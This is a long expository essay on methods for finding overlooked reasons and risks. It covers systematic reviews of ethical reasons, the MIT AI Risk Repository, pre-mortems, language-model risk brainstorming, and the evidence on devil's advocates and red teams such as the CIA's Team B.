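The *systematic review* comes from medicine. It answers a question using all the relevant studies, not just the ones the reviewer knows or likes. Reviewers set the question and the rules for including studies in advance, then search for every study that meets those rules. They judge how reliable each study is, combine the results, and describe the search in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

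### Reviewing reasons instead of results

Ethicists, lawyers and doctors have argued for decades about whether volunteers who test a company's new drug should be able to keep taking it after the trial ends. A committee writing rules on this can't read everything they have written.

Laurence McCullough and colleagues had proposed a kind of systematic review in which reviewers ask the ethical question itself, such as whether doctors may hide medicine in a patient's food, score the quality of each publication's reasoning, and draw an overall conclusion. Sofaer and Strech argued in *The Need for Systematic Reviews of Reasons* (2011) that this could mislead a committee. If the publications leave out good reasons, a conclusion drawn from them has little value, and even a complete set of reasons may support several reasonable conclusions, depending on how one weighs them. The scores are also unreliable,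 because it isn't clear how to score a paper that argues validly from a false premise, or one that makes a good argument and then a bad one.

Their alternative, which Strech and Sofaer, in *How to write a systematic review of reasons*, set out as a guide for other reviewers, goes roughly like this:

1. *Ask a factual question.* "Must researchers ensure access to the drug?" becomes "Which reasons have people given for the view that they should, or need not, ensure it?"
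2. *Search widely.* For the drug question, the reviewers searched databases in medicine, law and ethics, as well as theses, books, bibliographies and the notes of the publications they had already found.
3. *Apply fixed rules for inclusion.* A publication counted if it gave a reason on either side.
4. *Record every mention of a reason.* Reviewers note which side the reason is supposed to support and whether the author accepts or rejects it.
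5. *Group the mentions and count them.* Each mention gets a broad type and a narrow type. "Avoiding exploitation" is a broad type, and avoiding the exploitation of participants and of the countries that host the research are two narrow types within it.

The reviewers never grade the reasons. If the finding is only that somebody has published a certain reason, then the publication itself proves it.

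The fourth step records more than an ordinary list of pros and cons. One resident might cite higher house prices as a benefit of closing a street, while another cites them as an objection on behalf of tenants, who would pay more rent. A third might mention house prices only to dismiss them. A two-column list would force the compiler to choose one of these uses.

### How much a typical publication leaves out

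The review *Reasons Why Post-Trial Access to Trial Drugs Should, or Need not be* (2011) started from 2,060 publications and included 75.

| | Broad types of reason | Narrow types of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the whole review | 36 | 235 |
| Most in any one publication | 22 (61%) | 59 (25%) |
| Average in earlier, informal reviews | | 24 (10%) |

In *Did we describe what you meant?*, Mertz, Sofaer and Strech (2014) counted 781 mentions of reasons across the 75 publications, with a median of six per publication. A committee member who read one typical paper would therefore have seen less than 3% of the narrow types of reason.

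These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat. The total of 235 pools the reasons mentioned in all 75 publications, so no single publication could have exceeded it. The percentages also depend on how finely the reviewers divided the reasons, which is why the most complete publication covers 61% by one count and 25% by the other. An author who makes one careful argument also isn't trying to list every reason.

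Omissions in the official reports are harder to excuse. The US National Bioethics Advisory Commission was supposed to cover the subject, but according to Sofaer and Strech, its report omitted major types of reasons, not just narrow variants. So did a report from a UK national bioethics body.

The review also found a shift over time that a list of reasons would not show. Early publications often held that researchers must provide the drug afterwards to avoid exploiting people, and later ones increasingly rejected this. Prominent guidelines dated from the early period and assumed the older view, so a list of reasons copied from them would have been out of date.

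### Checking the reviewers' reading

A review like this depends on reading its sources correctly. To check this, Mertz and colleagues sent authors the passages that the reviewers had taken from their work, with the classification of each, and asked whether the classification was correct. They sent 64 questionnaires and got 13 back complete, covering 98 of the 781 mentions.

The authors accepted the classification of 77 mentions (79%) and wanted corrections to the other 21. Mertz, who had not worked on the original classification, rechecked those 21 and agreed that 14 were wrong. Only three of the 14 were in the wrong group. In the other 11, the reviewers had misread the author's position, for example by recording that an author didn't endorse a reason when the author did. Such errors could mislead anyone who uses such a review to see which side has more support.

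With so few replies, the true rate could be quite different. The questionnaire also tested precision but not recall. It showed authors the passages that the reviewers had picked out, so they could say whether those were right, but it didn't prompt them to look for reasons the reviewers had missed.

### Whether a reviewer needs to read everything

Papers repeat one another, so a reviewer may be able to capture every relevant idea without finding every relevant paper. The reviewer could stop when new publications no longer add reasons, much as the interviewer at the clinic did with pharmacists.

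Sofaer and Strech reply that this favours the reasons that authors publish most often. Those reasons may be the strongest or only the best publicised, perhaps because conflicts of interest led authors to prefer them. In their review, arguments based on rights were rare and poorly developed, and a partial reading could easily have missed them. A complete set of publications also lets reviewers see whether some arguments appear more often, in more influential journals or across more fields than others, and Sofaer and Strech found signs of all three.

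Who is right depends on what the list is for. Someone who reads 40 of the 75 publications at random has a 47% chance of missing a reason that only one of the 75 mentions. That hardly matters to a student who wants the main lines of the debate, but it matters a good deal to a committee worried about missing a single reason that could decide the question, because such a reason may appear in only a few publications. But a committee may also have to decide soon, and Sofaer and Strech admit that their own review was extremely time-consuming, though they hoped that later ones would go faster now that the method existed.

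### Whether arguments are data at all

Birchley and Ives (2022), in *Fallacious, misleading and unhelpful*, make a deeper objection. They think thorough literature reviews are useful, but they argue, for three main reasons, that nobody can do a *systematic* review of ethical arguments.

The usual check for bias makes no sense in a review of arguments. A medical reviewer can mark down a drug trial for bias, but an ethics paper is supposed to argue for a position. People also tend to find fault with arguments they disagree with, so reviewers who exclude "poor" arguments may introduce the bias they were trying to keep out.

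Sofaer and Strech avoid that problem by leaving out quality scores, but reviewers still have to decide which reasons are the same in order to group them. Birchley and Ives argue that this decision is already a judgement about the issue. They cite an experiment in which people classified behaviour that led to the death of a foetus as either "killing" or "letting die", and their answers followed the moral views they already held.

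They also worry that policymakers who receive a bare list of 235 reasons must rank them somehow, and may assume that the most common are the best. The name "systematic review" makes this worse, since doctors and officials associate it with nearly conclusive findings. Birchley and Ives looked at 43 works that cited one well-known review, on when doctors may override parents' decisions about a child's treatment. Several cited it as proof that ethicists agree, though Birchley and Ives think they don't. This example is weak evidence against reviews of reasons, because that review had itself claimed a consensus, as Birchley and Ives acknowledge, whereas a review of reasons draws no conclusion about who is right.

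Sofaer and Strech had anticipated some of this. They wrote that a committee should never get a review of reasons without a guide to the strong reasons and how to weigh them. They wanted reviews to warn readers against confusing common reasons with strong ones, and researchers to test whether the warning works. If it doesn't, they would give policymakers only the strong reasons and, if necessary, hide the counts. Selecting the strong reasons would bring back the quality judgements they had set out to avoid. Birchley and Ives doubt that warnings can work, and would rather have reviewers give their opinions openly and let policymakers read several such reviews.

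The objection about grouping seems less damaging when the aim is to find gaps in a list. Two reviewers with different moral views might divide the same passages into 150 types or 300, so a count such as 235 isn't very reliable. But if they publish the passages, readers can regroup them. The danger is that a reviewer will file an unfamiliar reason under a familiar heading, where nobody will notice it. The authors' corrections suggest that this didn't happen often in the trial-drug review, but each author judged only a few passages, not the whole scheme.

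### What the label guarantees

Readers can't always tell from the word "systematic" how a reviewer searched. Birchley and Ives cite two surveys led by Marcel Mertz. The first, in 2016, found 84 reviews of ethical literature published between 1997 and 2015, and the second added 76 reviews of empirical work on ethical topics. Of these 160 reviews, 65 called themselves systematic, and only 36 of those cited a method for conducting a systematic review.

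Birchley and Ives then did a small search and found 34 newer reviews or plans for reviews that used the label. Sixteen cited no method, and six cited Strech and Sofaer's. A reviewer can search well without citing a method, but Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of health care, warns that the effort is wasted if reviewers don't report clearly what they did and found.

Even reviewers who cite the same method apply it differently. *Gender-Affirming Surgery as a Treatment Option for Gender Dysphoria in Adults*, for example, follows Strech and Sofaer in asking which reasons people have given, but it includes only articles that meet certain quality criteria, which the original method was designed to do without. A weakly argued paper may contain the only mention of a good reason, so a reader looking for gaps should check the excluded articles.

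### Reasons that nobody published

Reviewers can find only the arguments that somebody wrote down in the places they searched, however thorough the search. Sofaer and Strech acknowledge that a review of academic literature may not properly represent the views of industry, regulators or trial participants. Such a review can also leave out people who don't write for journals, such as the bus driver who has to go round the closed street.

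Reviewers can show that some published arguments get more attention than others, but they can't correct for arguments that were never published. Swoboda and colleagues found that few people have worked out the sceptical case about AI risk in rigorous papers. If so, even a perfect review of academic papers will contain few sceptical arguments. The review might also look more trustworthy than an ordinary list with the same gap, because the reviewers could truthfully say they had searched the whole academic literature.

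### The AI Risk Repository

Researchers have also reviewed lists of hazards in this way. The AI Risk Repository is a public database of risks from AI that a team based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compiled from other people's lists. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) explains how the team built the database, and is unusually useful because it shows where each list came from.

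In April 2024, reviewers searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and seven collections of preprints for documents proposing a general classification of AI risks. The search and suggestions from experts produced 17,288 records. Two people screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from their choices and ranked the most promising records first. They planned to stop once four conditions held, including 50 irrelevant records in a row. They screened 7,945 records and left the other 9,343 unread.

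The team had picked four important papers in advance as a test, and the search was supposed to continue until it found all of them. When the other three conditions for stopping were met, one of the four papers was still missing. The software had ranked it several thousand places further down, which the team blamed on a bug. After they switched to a different model, the missing paper appeared within the first two records. Without the test papers, all their conditions for stopping would have been met before they found it. Anyone running a long search could do the same with little effort by choosing a few items that the search ought to find and checking whether it does.

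The database search was also not enough by itself. Of the 43 documents in the original collection, it supplied fewer than half:

| How the team found the document | Documents |
|---|---|
| Searching the databases | 21 |
| Following citations to and from documents already found | 13 |
| Asking authors and other experts | 9 |

The collection has kept growing since then, mostly through suggestions. It held 65 documents by March 2025, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that nine more were added that December. A journal article of the same name (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

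There are fewer than 1,725 different risks, because the team copied risks from each framework as they appeared there. A danger that 30 frameworks mention can therefore appear 30 times or more. Some entries are both a category and its own subcategories. When the total was 1,612, the team discarded 87 entries from one of its two classifications because they didn't fit its definition of a risk, and found 135 others too vague to classify by cause.

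### How complete the frameworks are

The team compared the frameworks by sorting the risks into seven domains and 23 subdomains, such as fraud, environmental harm and weapons. According to MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), the average framework in the 2024 version mentioned 34% of the subdomains. The most comprehensive mentioned 70%, and nearly a quarter of the frameworks mentioned less than 20%.

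The 2025 version has 24 subdomains, because the team added one for risks that arise when several AI systems interact. With 22 more documents, the average was still about a third (8 of 24). The best framework covered 19, which is 79%, although Slattery and colleagues print it as 70%. So the newer frameworks don't seem to have been much more complete than the older ones. Some subjects remained rare:

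| Subdomain | Share of documents, 2024 | Share of documents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 63% |
| Compromise of privacy | 61% | 59% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 59% | 56% |
| Competitive dynamics, such as a race between developers | 12% | 21% |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 12% | 16% |
| Risks from several interacting AI systems | (no such entry) | 5% |
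| AI welfare and rights | 2% | 3% |

Someone who read ten of the 2025 documents at random would have more than a 90% chance of reading about competition between developers, but less than a 30% chance of reading about AI welfare. Someone checking a list for gaps can therefore find most of the commonly discussed risks it omits by reading a few more lists, but will probably miss the rarely discussed ones.

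A framework can score low without being carelessly made. Eleven of the 65 documents dealt only with large language models and nine with generative AI, so some subdomains were less relevant to them. The score also gives every subdomain equal weight, so leaving out environmental harm lowers it as much as leaving out cyberattacks and weapons, even if a reader considers one more important.

The list of subdomains used to score the frameworks also has gaps. The team started from a 2022 classification by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind and added risks from the frameworks that didn't fit it. If no framework mentions a risk, then, none of them loses marks for omitting it. In 2024, for example, the list had no subdomain for interactions between AI systems, so leaving them out didn't lower a framework's score.

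The 65 documents are also not independent searches. The most common method, used in 20 of them, was an ordinary survey of existing literature, and only seven were systematic reviews. Another 25 didn't explain their method in any detail. Most of the documents mention discrimination and privacy, which may be partly because their authors read one another's work. If so, an estimate of the collection's completeness based on this overlap would be too high.

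The rules for inclusion leave out some risks by design. The team excluded documents that weren't in English or that covered only one category of risk, one industry or one place. This was sensible for comparing broad classifications, and the team registered most of the rules before searching, though it added two afterwards. But a specialist who notices a new danger will probably describe it first in a paper about that danger alone, and the repository can't include it until somebody puts it on a general list.

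## Pre-mortems

A new plan has no literature to review, so the people making it have to work out for themselves how it could fail, even though they have the most reason not to look for problems. In a *pre-mortem*, they assume that the plan has already failed and list the causes.

The research psychologist Gary Klein made the method popular. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes roughly five steps:

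1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially the kind they would normally keep quiet for fear of giving offence.
4. Each person in turn, starting with the project manager, reads out one new reason, and they continue until someone has recorded them all.
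5. The project manager later goes through the list, looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

Klein claims that pre-mortems have two main effects. People think of more causes when they explain a failure that has happened than when someone asks what might go wrong. Dissent also becomes acceptable, because the task is to find fault with the plan. In one of his examples, a team was planning software for military air campaigns. A man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the pre-mortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention.

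One person in that room already knew the problem and others knew the solution, so the exercise helped by getting them to speak, not by making them more imaginative. Imagining that failure is certain is supposed to help earlier, by bringing up causes nobody has thought of yet. The silent writing in step 3 could help people both think of causes and share them. Because the method combines several changes, a test can show that it works without showing which change made the difference.

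### The 30% figure

For the first effect, Klein cited a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He wrote that *prospective hindsight*, treating a future event as if it had already happened, makes people 30% better at "correctly" identifying the reasons for it.

The word "correctly" in Klein's sentence is a mistake. *The premortem*, an online chapter that compares the sentence with the original research, explains that Mitchell and her colleagues counted reasons but did not assess how good they were. People who treated an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who treated it as a possibility.

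The 1989 experiments varied whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain. Certainty strongly affected people's explanations, but timing had little effect. Imagining the future may therefore matter less than the leader's flat statement that the project failed.

A 30% longer list could be much better or slightly worse. Suppose a team lists ten causes of failure, five of which are real weaknesses, then adds three more after imagining that failure is certain. The team has found 60% more real weaknesses if all three are real, but if none are, it has only lowered the list's precision (the share of items that are real) from 50% to 38%.

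Other writers have repeated the stronger claim. *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) tells software teams that the method can help them identify reasons "correctly" 30% more. Mitchell and her colleagues had been more cautious in a sentence that the Journal of Accountancy quotes, writing that looking back on a future event "might improve decision-making".

### More causes and better ones

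The pre-mortem is well known, but few studies have tested it. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, found 278,000 Google results for it but described only five studies since Klein's article, and said that these made up most of the research.

The evidence is mixed on whether pre-mortems produce longer lists than other structured exercises do. In one experiment, 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, using either a pre-mortem or a worst-case scenario. The two methods did not differ significantly in how many reasons for failure or how many solutions people gave. In another, 82 people worked face to face, alone or in groups, on a complex and unfamiliar plan, and the pre-mortem produced more reasons. Pre-mortems may help more with unfamiliar plans, or one of the results may be due to chance. In both experiments, people gave different kinds of reasons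 depending on the method, so a team with time for two exercises might do better to use each method once than to repeat either.

The best evidence on quality comes from an experiment that Gallop and colleagues published in 2016. They randomly assigned 101 experienced managers and engineers from government and the defence industry to teams of four to six. Some teams, with 51 people in all, learned to do pre-mortems, and the others learned brainstorming. Each team then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan and recommend changes. The plan was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

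The plan came from a real case, so the researchers knew which serious risks the original planners had missed. A panel of senior faculty scored the teams' work without knowing which method each had used. A risk counted as high quality only if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. *The premortem* reports that the pre-mortem teams found significantly more high-quality risks, proposed more effective changes to the plan, and were better at identifying the risks the original planners had missed. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's dissertation on the experiment, reports that the pre-mortem beat brainstorming in three of its hypothesis tests.

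This is better evidence than a count of reasons, because the panel could compare the lists with events that happened. But 101 people make only about 17 to 25 teams, and they all worked on the same plan. The comparison may also have favoured the pre-mortem, because people brainstorming in a group tend to produce fewer unique ideas than the same number working alone, and Klein's procedure has everyone write alone first. If Gallop's teams followed it, some of their advantage may have come from writing alone. A fairer comparison would be with teams whose members first write down, alone, what *might* go wrong.

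Auditors have had similar results. Dickinson describes a 2009 experiment in which 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms identified more and better fraud risks with a pre-mortem than with brainstorming.

The largest field record comes from the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility in South Carolina. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, by EFCOG, a group of contractors who run US Department of Energy facilities, covers 39 pre-mortems there. Each took about three hours, and participants identified 1,232 risks in total, an average of 32 per session. Project teams then usually went through the work one activity at a time to look for more. Of the 425 risks that ended up on project registers, 313 (74%) came from pre-mortems and 112 from the later reviews.

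EFCOG concluded that pre-mortems find risks far more efficiently than other methods, but it gives no comparable figures for the others. The 74% also overstates recall, as any figure based on pooled findings does. About 19% of the risks found in the pre-mortems were major, and EFCOG says the proportion was essentially the same in the later reviews, so the pre-mortems did not catch the worst risks first. That would make about 20 of the 112 late additions major. EFCOG suggests that the later reviews found risks the pre-mortems had missed because the teams knew more about their projects by then, or because lists of topics to check helped.

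To counter the blind spots of a team that thinks alike, EFCOG recommends inviting a "wild card", somebody with broad experience and no direct connection to the project. Assuming the project has failed can prompt people to use what they know, but a team of engineers would still lack a nurse's knowledge of how patients behave.

### Confidence in the plan

Several experiments have measured people's confidence that a plan will work, which is easier than checking their lists. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an outbreak of H1N1 flu. Some did a pre-mortem, and others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a critique, or were in a control group. *The premortem* reports that confidence fell about twice as much after a pre-mortem as after either kind of list. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence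 rose most in the pre-mortem group.

In *Premortem*, a 2020 conference poster, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott asked whether the imagined outcome has to be a failure. They showed 53 students a university's plan for responding to a possible security breach. The plan gave users five days to change their email passwords. Students who imagined that the plan had completely failed lost more confidence than those who imagined complete success or did an unrelated task. Students who imagined success didn't differ from those who did the unrelated task, so treating an outcome as certain is not enough to lower confidence.

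In a second experiment with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference between those who did a pre-mortem alone and those who did one in a group. If the exercise reduced confidence mainly by making dissent safe, one might expect a bigger effect in groups, since someone working alone has nobody to offend. But students judging a password policy have little to fear from speaking up, and 43 people are too few to rule out a sizeable difference. The evidence for Klein's second claim is still mostly his examples.

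Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Koriat and colleagues could check this with general-knowledge questions because they had the answers, but nobody knows how well the flu plan would have worked. Some of the drop may also come from the instructions, because telling people that a plan has failed catastrophically before asking how confident they are in it hints that they should report low confidence.

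### Whether plans turn out better

Very few studies have followed a plan through to its result. In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 members of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps at Michigan Technological University worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a short pre-mortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the other half. With the pre-mortem, teams had better plans, made fewer errors and were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and they took no longer overall. (A later account of the experiment gives the number of cadets as 52 and also reports fewer errors and less fixation.)

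The study compared each team with itself, which removes the effect of differences in ability between teams, and it tested the pre-mortem against a real alternative. It is therefore good evidence that a pre-mortem can improve results on short physical tasks, where a mistake shows up within minutes. It is much weaker evidence about projects that take years, or about dangers that may never happen.

Over longer periods, teams may list a problem and then do little about it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams (68 people) who spent a year developing games. Each team did a pre-mortem early in the year, and on average they gave 17.8 distinct reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to address them. Excessive complexity, such as too many levels, was one of the main worries, yet few teams scaled back their designs.

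In Klein's procedure, the project manager decides what to do with the list, and that manager is often among the people most committed to the plan. A team could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand who will check whether the plan has changed and when they will do it.

### Lists written by language models

A pre-mortem makes it safer for people to voice doubts that might offend their boss. A language model doesn't need that protection and can write a pre-mortem in seconds, but it is unclear whether the model can identify the risks that matter.

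Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* A *crux* is a question whose answer would change someone's conclusion. They had models write nine forecasts for each of 59 college basketball games and about 30 for each of 15 other events, such as whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy. They then compared pairs of finished forecasts to find factual questions on which the two differed. They also used several differently worded prompts to ask models to name the cruxes in advance.

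The cruxes the model predicted had little in common with the questions on which the forecasts differed. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, the model predicted that the forecasts would depend on free throws. One question on which they differed was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Reading one finished forecast helped the model, but it still missed many of the cruxes.

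Reber and colleagues say that the models did worse than a random shuffle. They grouped cruxes with the same meaning and counted how many groups contained both predicted and actual cruxes. Then they shuffled the labels "predicted" and "actual" and counted again. The second count shows how much overlap to expect if both lists came from the same source. The models' lower overlap means that the two lists differ systematically, not that the models did worse than guessing. Part of the difference may be that the predicted cruxes were more general.

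The experiment also had no human comparison, and people might be just as bad at predicting where their forecasts will differ. Most of the models were small, but Reber and colleagues cite a separate benchmark, CruxBench, which measures how far prediction markets move when the answer to a named crux becomes known. Even the strongest model tested on it scored only 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for picking the moment at random.

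These results suggest that one can also search by collecting several complete forecasts and looking for where they disagree, instead of asking for the important questions in advance. For the basketball games, the number of distinct cruxes rose from 4 with two forecasts to 28 with nine, and showed no sign of levelling off. Members of a team could do the same by each writing a separate account of how the project will go and then comparing them.

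A model's list may also give people a useful starting point. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) had language models play people with a stake in a companion chatbot, such as developers, users and regulators. Each simulated person suggested others whom the chatbot might affect, and the models passed ideas around the resulting network. The researchers prioritized risks raised by simulated people who connected otherwise separate groups.

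They then recruited 40 young chatbot users from non-Western countries and divided them into 11 teams. Some teams started from the models' list and others from a list that 45 AI practitioners had written. Every team used a Futures Wheel, an exercise in which people write down the consequences of a starting item, then the consequences of those. Teams that started from the models' list named substantially more risks than the other teams, including more of the systemic risks that practitioners tend to overlook.

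This was not a pre-mortem, because nobody assumed that the chatbot had failed, and people still did the final search. A longer list of risks could also include more unimportant ones. To find out whether a model can replace a team, researchers would have to give both the same plan and compare their lists with what later went wrong. A fair test would need a plan whose outcome nobody knows yet, because a model's training data might include the outcome of a past case such as Gallop's torpedo.

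## Red teams, devil's advocates and prizes for criticism

People can look for faults in their own plan, as in a pre-mortem, or ask someone else to do it. A *red team* is a group assigned to attack someone else's argument or plan, and a *devil's advocate* is one person with the same job. They may raise objections without necessarily believing them, unlike a genuine dissenter, who believes the objections and raises them without being asked. Offering prize money for good criticism may also attract objections from outsiders.

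Critics can fail to find the missing item, or find it and not be taken seriously. Assigned critics who think the plan is fine may not search hard, as Wolfe and Britt's essays suggested. Dissenters will probably search harder, but mainly for objections that fit their own view, and many groups have no dissenters. Outsiders who want a prize have a reason to search, but mostly for what the sponsor will reward.

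The Catholic Church has used both assigned critics and real ones. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) that from 1587 a devil's advocate argued against each candidate for sainthood. The Church dropped the traditional role in 1983, but later invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against making her a saint. It heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant.

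### Assigned and genuine dissent

Nemeth had doubted for years that people can fake dissent usefully. In her first experiment on the question, participants discussed a personal injury case by computer in what seemed to be groups of four, and had to agree on compensation. The messages they received from the others were written in advance. The participants all favoured a low sum, below $150,000. In some groups one of the other members argued for a high sum, either because that was supposedly her own opinion or because the experimenter had supposedly asked her to play devil's advocate. Her arguments were the same in both cases.

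Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts. Those who had faced a genuine dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides fairly evenly. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original position than those who had faced the dissenter.

A second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether the devil's advocate's own opinion matters. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds. Some groups didn't know the advocate's opinion, some knew she disagreed with what she was arguing, and some knew she agreed with it. None of these versions made a significant difference to the number or quality of solutions that people suggested afterwards. Only a genuine dissenter, using the same script, led people to suggest more solutions.

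Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a part because they can't change her mind. The listeners may also have been responding rationally to the evidence, since the opinion of a colleague who has thought about a plan and sincerely rejects it is some evidence against it, while an advocate's assignment is not. But that doesn't explain the third version, in which everybody knew that the advocate believed what she was arguing.

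The scripts made the comparison fair, but they also meant that no critic had to find objections. The experiments therefore show how criticism affects the people who hear it, but not whether an assigned critic finds as many objections as a genuine dissenter. If a team writes down every objection it hears, the critic's own points will be on the list either way. But with an assigned critic, the team may miss further ideas that a genuine dissenter would have prompted in everyone else.

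*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three had initially preferred the same option, and in others one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Here too, real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported the option they favoured.

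Real disagreement and a devil's advocate can also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied groups deciding whether to keep putting money into a losing option. Groups that had mixed opinions and also used a devil's advocate were less inclined to persist. Perhaps the role made it easier for people to say what some of them already thought.

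### Compared with no critic at all

An assigned critic may be worse than a genuine dissenter but still better than no critic. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who weren't, according to a summary by De Dreu and Weingart (2003). This doesn't contradict Nemeth's results, because she mainly compared devil's advocates with genuine dissenters.

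In *dialectical inquiry*, the critic attacks the existing plan and also proposes a rival one. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that both this method and devil's advocacy had improved group performance compared with following an expert's recommendation without organised conflict. A rival plan could help reveal omissions, since it may depend on assumptions the original planners never considered.

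Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies spanning fifty years. Experiments favoured the devil's advocate, while case studies in real organisations supported dialectical inquiry. The experiments mostly used students, whereas the case studies involved working managers with a leader in charge, so the case studies may be more relevant to real planning. But a company that tries only one method on a plan can't know how well the other would have worked.

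### Team B

The best-known red team in intelligence work is "Team B", which challenged American estimates of Soviet strength in 1976. A board of outside advisers to President Ford thought the CIA and other agencies had been underestimating Soviet nuclear weapons. It proposed that outsiders examine the same secret data to see whether they reached different conclusions. William Colby, the director of the CIA, blocked the idea in 1975, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it the next year.

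There were three outside teams. According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), one studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, one the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and one Soviet strategy and objectives. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, is the one people usually mean by "Team B". The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that two generals and Paul Wolfowitz, later a deputy defence secretary, attended.

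The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) judged the procedure but not who was right about the Soviet Union. It found that the two technical teams had made a clearly constructive contribution, with give and take on both sides. The team on Soviet objectives represented only one segment of expert opinion, and the committee considered its outcome "predetermined". That team also spent much of its effort attacking old estimates instead of writing alternatives to the current one. The agencies added to the problems by sending fairly junior analysts to debate famous opponents. In a separate statement, Senator Gary Hart called the exercise little more than camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker.

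Team B's verdict was predetermined, so it is no evidence about Soviet aims, but some of the team's individual arguments had a basis in fact. The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a historical chapter by the former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff, describes large underestimates in the 1960s. In 1964, US intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. Garthoff also describes *mirror-imaging*, the habit of assuming that an opponent thinks as you do, which was one of Team B's main complaints. American analysts kept expecting the Soviet Union to care most about weapons that could reach America, but it also put great weight on forces for fighting in Europe and Asia.

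But Team B itself overestimated Soviet strength. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice as many as it actually had. The CIA had also correctly judged, against Air Force intelligence, that the Soviet Union would use the Backfire for regional missions and not for attacks on America. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* reports that the historian Anne Hessing Cahn found some of the CIA estimates Team B attacked as too low, particularly of military spending, were actually too high. Garthoff later concluded that virtually all the team's criticisms "proved to be wrong", according to the online encyclopedia entry *Team B*.

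The team still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues, in an introduction to extracts from the team's report, that some of the faults the team identified, such as studying each weapons programme in isolation, still affect American intelligence. A reader can accept this and still reject the team's forecasts, because critics can be right that analysts have a blind spot but wrong about what the analysts are missing.

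### Why a few famous cases can't show a success rate

Israel's military intelligence service had concluded that war was unlikely before Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack in October 1973. It then created a small office to act as a permanent devil's advocate and argue against the service's assessments. The office, known by an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely", still existed in October 2023, when Hamas's attack also surprised Israel.

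The surprise alone doesn't show that such offices don't work. An office may fail to notice a danger, or may warn of it and be ignored, and those failures have different remedies. The office may also have prevented earlier mistakes, which would be hard to find out because prevented mistakes rarely become famous and most of the record is secret.

The opposite error is to credit an office whenever it objected before a disaster. Suppose an intelligence service makes 100 assessments and 10 are wrong. One devil's advocate must object every time, while another objects only when unconvinced:

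| Rule for objecting | Objections to the 10 wrong assessments | Objections to the 90 right ones | Chance that an assessment is wrong, given an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Only when unconvinced | 6 | 18 | 25% |

After each failure, a newspaper could truthfully report that the first advocate had warned against the assessment. Yet the service learns nothing from that advocate's objections, because the advocate would have objected whether or not the assessment was right. The second advocate missed four of the ten failures, but an objection from that advocate should make the service two and a half times as worried as before. To tell the two advocates apart, someone would have to record every objection, including those against assessments that turned out to be right.

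A devil's advocate who must always object can still be useful by finding specific arguments or by saying honestly how strong each objection is. Because the advocate would object in any case, an objection alone is not evidence of a problem, and the service has to judge each one on its merits.

### Testing structured techniques

Intelligence agencies also use written procedures to challenge an analyst's first answer. These procedures, called *structured analytic techniques*, include devil's advocacy, contests between two teams, and checklists of assumptions. American agencies began using them much more after wrongly concluding that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. But Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found that the agencies had made little effort to check whether the techniques helped.

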